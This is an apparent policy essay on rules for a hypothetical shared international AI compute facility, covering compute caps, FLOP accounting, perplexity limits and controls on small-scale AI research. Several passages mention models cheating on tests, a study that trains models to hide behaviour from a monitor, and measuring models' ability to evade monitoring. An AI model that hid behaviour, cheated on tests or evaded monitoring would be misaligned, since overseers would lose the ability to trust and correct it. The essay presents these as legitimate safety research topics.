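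The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and stopped other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the administration banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

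The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August a California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to accept a supplier's limits on use.

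The Pentagon's objection would apply to a pooled facility too. The appeals court took seriously the possibility of an overly constrained model shutting down unexpectedly and making a military operation fail. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the forces that depend on that supplier. The operator of a pooled facility would need such control, because it could not enforce any of its limits without the power to stop a job.

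The facility would have one advantage over Anthropic, since its member governments would have agreed to the conditions when they signed the treaty. But a later defence minister might reject them, and a government that pays for part of the machine can threaten to withdraw its money. The facility would also need broader conditions than Anthropic's. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would not reassure the other members, so the treaty would have to protect the citizens of every member country.

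### A rule for the invented facility

The best basic rule is probably to ban weapons work and mass surveillance for all applicants. When a defence ministry or intelligence agency controls the applicant or pays for the project, the operator should also require openness, and classified work should stay at national sites. This would let in some military users without asking the operator to trust them about work it cannot see. An army could still free up its own chips by moving harmless work to the shared facility, but the other members would at least get the published results.

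The military hospital could then train its model if inspectors may examine it. The air force's weather service could develop a forecasting model and publish it, but should run its daily forecasts on its own country's computers, so that no pilot depends on an account that the operator may have to suspend. The university would have to show the operator any defence contract that pays for the project. If the contract lets the ministry keep the results from both the public and the inspectors, the operator should refuse the project.

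The decision on Application C depends on who runs the laboratory. If an army runs it, the operator should refuse, because publishing the weights could be dangerous and inspectors could not track every copy inside a military institute. If a health ministry runs it, the project can be checked against the technical limits and then go to the review board.

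## Setting and counting the limit on a single training run

Proposed caps on AI training runs differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which name a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would ban those above 10^25. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and the April 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) would both set the ban at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

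The choice of limit affects how much work the operator of a shared facility has to do. The last two columns of the table assume H100 chips at 40% utilisation, as in the invented facility.

| Draft | Ban above | Approval or licence from | Time for the whole facility to reach the ban | Chips needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 days | 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 1 month | 800 |
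| Aguirre; *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years | 80,000 |

With a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the facility would be too small to exceed the limit in any useful time, and none of the three applications would need a licence. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre also cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s respectively. The invented facility runs at 9.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, just under the lower cap.

A high ceiling is also easier to enforce outside the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. However, a high ceiling allows much more powerful models. Suppose the invented facility's members choose 10^24, which gives the operator the most work.

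### The draft agreement's three lines

Scher and colleagues set their lowest threshold at 10^22 FLOP because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Models of that size have also seemed harmless so far. Above the threshold, developers must estimate the computation in advance and use only training methods from an approved list, and inspectors must see the code and data before they approve a run. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

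The second limit, 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can stop people from making large changes to them.

The ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin in case algorithms improved. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

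The largest models are far above all three lines. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It also reports that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If that growth continued for two years after Llama 3, the largest runs of 2026 would be between 6 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, since leading developers rarely publish the figure.

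According to the commentary, the second limit is meant for models that existed before the treaty, but the article bans "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP, and the draft defines post-training as any training after a model's first, general phase. Read literally, the article would let a start-up spend 5 × 10^23 FLOP on the first phase of a new model but not 2 × 10^23 on the second, although the total is well below 10^24. The definition of a training run also leaves unclear whether successive runs on the same model are added together. If they aren't, eleven runs of 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP would put more than 10^24 into an existing model without breaking either limit. The facility's rules should settle both points.

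### Exceptions, and a lower line for biology

The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. Such projects could exceed 10^24 under supervision, or receive approval between 10^22 and 10^24 unless there was a reason to refuse it. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

The medical exception would be a mistake for application C, the biological sequence model. At 6 × 10^22 FLOP it falls in the middle band, and a laboratory that wants to design vaccines can reasonably call its work medical technology. The project that most needs scrutiny would then start with a presumption in its favour. The facility should exclude models of DNA, proteins and viruses from the exception.

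A facility could also set a lower limit for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for these models. Application C would have been below even that. With a general cap of 10^24, the same thousandfold ratio would put the biological limit at 10^21, which the invented facility would reach in about four minutes. A limit that low is only useful as a trigger for review, and the subject of application C already sends it to the review board.

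### Fixed and proportional limits on fine-tuning

The 10^23 line is the same for every existing model. A limit can instead be set as a share of the computation used to train the original model. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security set such a limit for data-centre operators approved in advance to receive American AI chips. They could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used in its original training. This condition covered only very large models, because the export rules of the time controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

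The European Commission uses a ratio of one third for a different purpose. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the computation that trained the original becomes the provider of a new model and takes on a provider's legal duties. The rule does not forbid the modification. The table shows what each ratio would allow if a facility used it as a cap.

| Original training (FLOP) | Fixed limit | 25% of the original | One third of the original |
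|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 (the model in application A) | 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 10^23 | 1.25 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |

For the largest model, a 25% rule would allow a training run that occupies the whole facility for a year and uses six times as much computation as GPT-4's training. A ratio alone therefore allows the most extra training for the models that are already the most powerful.

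The argument for a ratio is that a fixed limit ignores how much computation a model needs. According to Erben and colleagues, the later phases used about 20% of the training computation for R1, a DeepSeek model that works through problems step by step. That equals 25% of the first phase, so the American ratio would only just have allowed it. The fixed limit would have stopped the work about an eighth of the way through for a model of R1's size. Under a cap, however, stopping the work early is a reason to keep the fixed limit, because the later phases greatly improved the model's reasoning.

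Even a limit of 10^23 FLOP may be too high for some models. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after further training that took about 2% as much computation as its original training. For a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the fixed limit would allow more than 3%.

A ratio is more useful for small models. Suppose an applicant downloads a model that took 10^22 FLOP to train and adds 9 × 10^22. The added training is within the fixed limit, but it makes up nine-tenths of the finished model's total, so calling it fine-tuning is misleading. The facility could keep 10^23 as the cap and use the one-third test to decide when to treat the result as a new model, subject to stricter checks. Application A needs only 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is a twenty-fourth of the cap and less than a thousandth of the original training, so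 it passes every test.

### What to count

Any limit gives applicants a reason to make their projects look small. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training R1, the "teacher" model whose output was used for part of V3's training.

Casper and colleagues would count all the computation a developer uses on a project, including failed attempts and rival versions that it later discards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended leaving out discarded branches, but Casper and colleagues regard that exclusion as a loophole. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower count that includes computation that directly changes the final model's weights or produces training material specific to that model. They leave out computation used to produce material that other projects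 could reuse.

Both methods count reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers or actions and training strengthens the ones that score well. Generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in practice games and only 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. An operator who counted only the computation used to update the weights would have missed more than 99% of the total.

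The two methods differ on synthetic data, meaning text or other training material that a model produces. If a teacher model writes worked solutions, the narrow count excludes the computation used to write them because anyone can reuse the solutions. The broad count includes that computation and, if the developer also trained the teacher, the computation used to train it. Casper and colleagues make an exception for models and data that other people have released for free, because the applicant often cannot find out what went into them and everyone else has them too. They suggest cancelling the exception if the same developer released the material within about six months before the project began, so that a company cannot publish a half-finished model, download it and restart the count from zero.

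They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. A pooled facility would need to do the same for companies that merely share an owner.

Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse images from training data, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. That seems reasonable, though applicants will be tempted to describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

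Tracking small items matters more under a cap than under EU law. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of items that together make up less than 20% of the total. An error of that size does little harm under EU law, because crossing the threshold brings extra duties. Under a cap of 10^24, these items could reach 2 × 10^23, twice the draft's allowance for changing an existing model.

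Less precise operations should also count in full toward the limit. Scher and colleagues count the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as one operation even though a chip can do it faster.

### A project ledger for application B

The operator could keep a running ledger of each model's computation, starting with the first test run and never resetting. The ledger would stay with the weights, so a second applicant who trained the model further would start from the total already recorded. Before each job, the operator would reserve the estimated computation from what remains of the 10^24 FLOP limit. Afterwards it would replace the estimate with the measured amount.

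Application B gives 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 30 billion parameters. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes 2. The operator could ask the start-up for an itemised plan and then update it as the work goes on.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty test runs of a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each | 20 × 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
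| A first attempt, abandoned after 600 billion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 6 × 10^11 | 1.08 × 10^23 |
| The main run, 3 trillion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^12 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
| Synthetic data, 300 billion tokens written by a free 20-billion-parameter teacher | 2 × 2 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning: generating 1 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^22 |
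| Reinforcement learning: training on the best 200 billion tokens | 6 × 3 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| **Total** | | **7.6 × 10^23** |

The total is 40% higher than the figure on the application form but still within the limit. Suppose the operator then searches its records for the investor who owns 27% of the start-up and finds that he also controls the company that trained the teacher. That company released the teacher four months before the project began. Training it on 2.5 trillion tokens took 6 × 2 × 10^10 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the operator treats the two companies as one developer, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit.

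The narrow count would include only the main run and the reinforcement learning, which would put the same project at 6.4 × 10^23. The accounting rule can therefore determine whether a project is legal, so the members should choose one before anyone applies.

The broad count suits a cap better because applicants will try to hide computation in whatever the rule leaves out. However, it can penalize applicants for honest failures. Without the abandoned attempt, the total would have been 9.5 × 10^23, just inside the limit. The operator could remove a failed attempt from the count if the facility's equipment caused the failure and staff have confirmed that the applicant did not keep the weights. Other failed attempts should count, since an applicant could stop a useful run, call it a failure and continue from the saved weights.

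The measurement also has some error. An operator can estimate compute with the parameter-based formula or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilisation. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the hardware estimate for application B were 1.4 times the ledger's 7.6 × 10^23, it would be over the limit even without counting the teacher. Erben and colleagues suggest using the geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two estimates), which here gives 9 × 10^23. The facility could adopt that rule and ask for an explanation whenever the gap is unusually large. Checking what the chips were actually doing is a separate task.

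### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If these improvements multiply the value of each operation by g every year, then after t years a run of C operations is worth

effective compute = C × g^t

measured in operations under the original methods. A run at the 10^24 limit would then grow in value as follows.

| Yearly improvement, g | After one year | After two years | After three years |
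|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^26 |

These values of g are illustrations, and the true value may be changing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that OpenAI's models have been improving at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs also improve prediction, so g has not necessarily risen sevenfold. But a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that more efficient use of computation accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

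The members could lower the limit to C ÷ g^t to keep the effective limit constant. With g at 3, this would make application B's main run illegal in under seven months. After two years the limit would be 1.1 × 10^23, which nine H100s could reach in a year. The draft agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so people could exceed the limit without using a supervised site. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research that lowers the computation a model needs.

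Someone must be able to change the limit quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Casper and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds every three or six months. Erben and colleagues also want two reviews a year, but they suggest raising the EU's current threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for regulators to examine, so it should rise as the leading models grow, but a cap meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach has to fall as methods improve.

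### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on what models have learned. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends measuring how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

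log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A lower number means better prediction. A model that always assigned the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Researchers also call this number the loss. Pre-training, the first, general phase of training, works by reducing it.

OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on a set of its own code, where lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra and Denain calculate that the score falls by 0.156 a year in 2026. At that pace, a developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five to six months.

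Under the central proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called a week later for limits on how capable AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up.

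Better pre-training methods lower the loss even if the amount of computation stays the same, so a fixed FLOP ceiling weakens as those methods improve. This is the ceiling's main fault, and a limit on perplexity would avoid it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the drawbacks are that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning, that developers can shift the number through their choice of training setup or test format, and that a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

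The evidence for the first drawback is strong. According to oaoage, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 to GPT-4o's 127. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve about half as fast as the best open models overall. If that held for the leading companies, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It might do less, because developers would put more effort into whatever the cap did not restrict.

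Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but not the effect of one company training on more text like that in the test.

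A pooled facility could solve part of this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character. It would still need the FLOP ledger, which counts reinforcement learning and gives an answer before training starts. Neither measure would catch a better reinforcement learning method that made a model more capable without using more computation. oaoage reports that Anthropic wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The facility could run similar tests on copies of application B's model saved during training, and pause the job if the results were more worrying than the reviewers expected, even if it had 2 × 10^23 FLOP left in the ledger.

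## Judging small-scale research that could advance frontier AI

A project ledger records the computation that goes into one model, but not the computation that other developers later save by copying a method. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer in 2017, the design behind almost all current language models. The paper's experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which the hypothetical facility could do in ten seconds. None of the proposed caps would have stopped them, because even the strictest requires approval only above 10^22 FLOP.

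An operator who looked only at the size of each job would approve, without further review, a small experiment that led to an advance as important as the Transformer. Anyone could then use the new method to train a stronger model at the compute limit, or to make a secret training run cheaper.

### How little computation new methods have needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 methods used to pre-train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each method, Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft agreement, added up the computation used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. The last column of the table below converts some of the results into time on the invented facility.

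| Method | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on the whole facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 2 seconds |
| AdamW | Sets how far each weight shifts during training | 1.76 × 10^19 | 4 seconds |
| Transformer | Basic design of current language models | 4 × 10^19 | 10 seconds |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.37 × 10^20 | 35 seconds |
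| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation by moving less data | 6.22 × 10^20 | 2.6 minutes |

About half of the 36 methods would have been possible under a cap equal to the computation that trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about half would have been possible for a team limited to eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without training a whole model. One of these nine, ZeRO, spreads the memory needed for training over many chips. Its developers used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, but a FLOP ledger would have recorded almost no computation.

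Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett's catalogue of pre-training methods includes only those that companies have published. It also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers used more computation than it records. But they had little reason to save computation and could probably have managed with less under a cap.

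Because these experiments need so little compute, refusing them has a limited effect. A group with 16 H100s of its own, which the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, could repeat the Transformer experiments in under two hours. Refusal matters more when research needs many chips, which may become more common. Barnett finds that the computation used to develop new methods grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the typical method in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s to develop.

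### Gains that appear only at scale

Other evidence suggests that a cap would slow research more than Barnett expects. By an earlier estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern Transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, accounted for a factor of 7.9.

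Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of data contributed another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

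They infer that limits on computation, including legal ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers without large computers could miss a method that helps only in large models, because it may look unimpressive in a small test. However, the factor of 352 is projected from very small models, and the experiments leave out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023.

The two papers are compatible because Barnett measured how much compute it took to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much benefit the method gave later. The Transformer took little compute to invent and became more valuable as models grew. Unfortunately, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is 77 times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues projected the factor of 352, so runs below the ceiling would still get most of the benefit.

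Their work does suggest that testing a new design at several sizes is a warning sign, because the applicant is probably checking whether the design's advantage grows. Runs of 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP would together take the whole facility less than five minutes, and the draft agreement would not require approval for any of them.

### Controlled research, prohibited research and approved techniques

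Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. Article VIII of their draft covers training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the computation it needs. It also covers methods for training outside monitored sites, better AI chips, and better ways of making them.

The draft treaty would leave it to a Research Controls division of the technical body to classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research may go ahead, but the state has to monitor it and let the division review it. Nobody may do prohibited research, and states may not help with it by funding, teaching, publishing or hosting it. The ban on hosting would apply directly to a pooled facility, so its members could break the treaty by admitting a prohibited project.

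The technical body would also keep the list of approved techniques for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The list would include model designs, optimisers, data selection and reinforcement learning, but not prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged. If inspectors found a novel method in the code, it would be evidence of restricted research.

Article IV of the draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without oversight, but Article VIII restricts research of any size, so a small experiment can be illegal even though no inspector has to see it first. To find such work, the draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and auditors placed in high-risk organisations.

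A pooled facility could close the gap on its own machines by checking every job, whatever its size, against the list. Jobs that use only listed techniques would skip the research review. That would probably clear most applicants, including the university group in application A, which wants to fine-tune a model using standard methods. Anyone using an unlisted technique would have to explain what it does and whether it would also work on a general-purpose model.

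The facility should not automatically refuse a workload for using an unlisted technique, because the draft permits and encourages research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. A hospital, for example, may need an unusual way to train a model on scans. But the draft gives no criteria for adding a technique to the list. The members would need to set some, because otherwise useful unlisted medical methods could never be used above 10^22 FLOP.

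### A more efficient optimiser

Suppose a mathematics department wants to test an optimiser, the rule that uses a model's errors to adjust its weights. The department expects this optimiser to cut training computation by a third. The whole project needs 10^20 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Adam, a widely used optimiser, over an older method stayed about the same as models grew. A small test can therefore show roughly what a large run would gain, so this research can be done with little compute. But the gain is easy to overestimate, because the older method may do nearly as well with careful tuning. The operator should not put much trust in the applicant's own forecast of the gain.

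Cutting computation by a third makes each operation 1.5 times as effective. It is unclear whether that is a "dramatic" reduction under Article VIII, and the commentary adds to the uncertainty by calling for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Three such gains multiplied together would give a factor of 3.4, slightly more than the threefold yearly improvement that worries Scher and colleagues. In practice the total would probably be smaller. The components that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have given a factor of 21.7 if their separate gains had multiplied, but together they gave 7.9.

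Testing the department's optimiser only on weather models would not help much, because the same optimiser can usually train a language model. The operator should treat a new general-purpose optimiser as restricted, whatever model it is tested on, and ask the division for a ruling. A weather service that only wants better forecasts can use an optimiser from the list.

### A safety experiment

Safety research is harder to classify, since some of it also makes models more capable. Suppose a laboratory trains small models to hide an unwanted behavior and then tests whether a new monitoring tool can find it. The tool reads the models' internal values without changing their weights, so it is not a training method. The operator can admit the project if the laboratory trains its test models with listed techniques.

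A second laboratory wants to change reinforcement learning so that models stop cheating on their tests. If the change works, it will probably also make the models better at the tasks themselves, and Article VIII could then restrict it. The draft exempts safety evaluations only from the limits on training runs, and Article VIII has no similar exception for safety research.

This is a serious flaw by the draft's own standards. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers have spent years solving AI safety problems, so a rule that blocked the experiments would prolong the halt. But a blanket exemption would be easy to abuse.

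The facility could admit the second laboratory's project as controlled research. The laboratory would start with small models and report gains in general ability as well as in honesty. If general ability rose much more than expected, the laboratory would need new approval before trying a larger model.

### A compression method for poorer countries

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is too much for a single H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip. Suppose a group of African universities wants to develop a way to compress models like this with little loss of quality, so that clinics and schools can run existing models cheaply.

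The commentary counts advances in inference algorithms as part of the progress that the ban has to stop, so the project is not clearly exempt even though the article's first category concerns training methods. One reason to count them is that low-precision arithmetic can also speed up training, and Barnett includes such methods in the catalogue. Another is that more efficient inference reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning. Compression would also let an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s hold 36 copies of the model instead of nine, ignoring working memory.

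The operator should still admit the project. Its users are the people a shared facility is supposed to serve, and compressing a finished model does not by itself make the model more capable. The operator could treat the project as controlled research, on the condition that the group works only on models that are already public and agrees not to test the method in training. Other people could still adapt a published method for training, so the division should review the results before publication.

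### When inference is AI research

A research project can also consist entirely of inference. An AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, can propose a training method, write the code and analyse the results. Scher and colleagues knew of this problem but thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much in this way. They also wrote that governance would have to cover inference once AI could automate much of AI development.

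Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the share had been below 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

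Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude judge how far AI had automated them. Claude's ratings of its own work are weak evidence, and the share of tasks automated does not measure how much faster the research went. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

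Claude is also getting better at choosing what to try next. At difficult points in real research sessions, it matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

At the invented facility, even a small inference account could amount to a large research staff. Running a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 40% utilisation, 100 chips would produce about 24 billion tokens a day, enough for about 5,600 agents each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Inference often runs at much lower utilisation, but even 4% would support 560 agents. The ledger would record none of this unless the output became training data.

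Agents still need computers on which to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If agents multiplied the labour by ten and the computation for experiments stayed fixed, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). If both grew tenfold, it would be ten times as fast. Tadepalli says that METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, but that the true share is below half because the company probably also gave its researchers more computation. Tadepalli takes this as an argument for limiting research computation. The operator can limit it on its own machines, but an applicant could run the agents there and the experiments on 16 H100s at home.

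A rule that treats all inference as safe would be out of date. The think tank IFP proposes that if automated AI research becomes too risky, companies should move computing power and staff to safety work or to inference and new applications. Moving computing power to inference makes sense if it runs a hospital's chatbot, but not if it runs agents that design optimisers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log external inference, such as serving customers, separately from internal inference.

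The facility could separate AI research from other uses of inference by requiring applicants for large inference accounts to state who will receive the output and whether agents will write or test AI training code. If agents will do that work, the operator should judge the project by the same rules as research done by people. It could approve a thousand agents that answer farmers' questions but refuse fifty that look for better training methods.

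The declaration will be hard to check. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inference is difficult to monitor because it requires knowing about every running copy of a model. They suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They thought a few years of work would probably make this feasible for 2024 models, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

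### Vague rules, academic freedom and advance rulings

Researchers could fairly object that they cannot tell what is forbidden. Article VIII sets no numerical thresholds for "significantly" or "dramatically", and the commentary is broader than the article. A cautious university might drop harmless projects, and a bolder one might go ahead with dangerous ones.

Narrower categories would help. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out particular experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The facility could likewise publish a list of work that needs a ruling, including new general-purpose optimisers, new model designs tested at several sizes, and training spread across sites. A list will miss unexpected developments, which is why Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict entirely different approaches to AI. The operator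 would therefore still need the power to refer an unlisted project to the division.

The threat to academic freedom is harder to answer, because the draft would stop professors from publishing or teaching prohibited research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend it here because better methods would eventually make consumer computers dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those machines. They add that progress can come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the Transformer alone equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

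Precedents for controlling research are not all encouraging. The United States classed cryptography as a defence article until 1996, which held back its development and use by private firms. American law also treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech.

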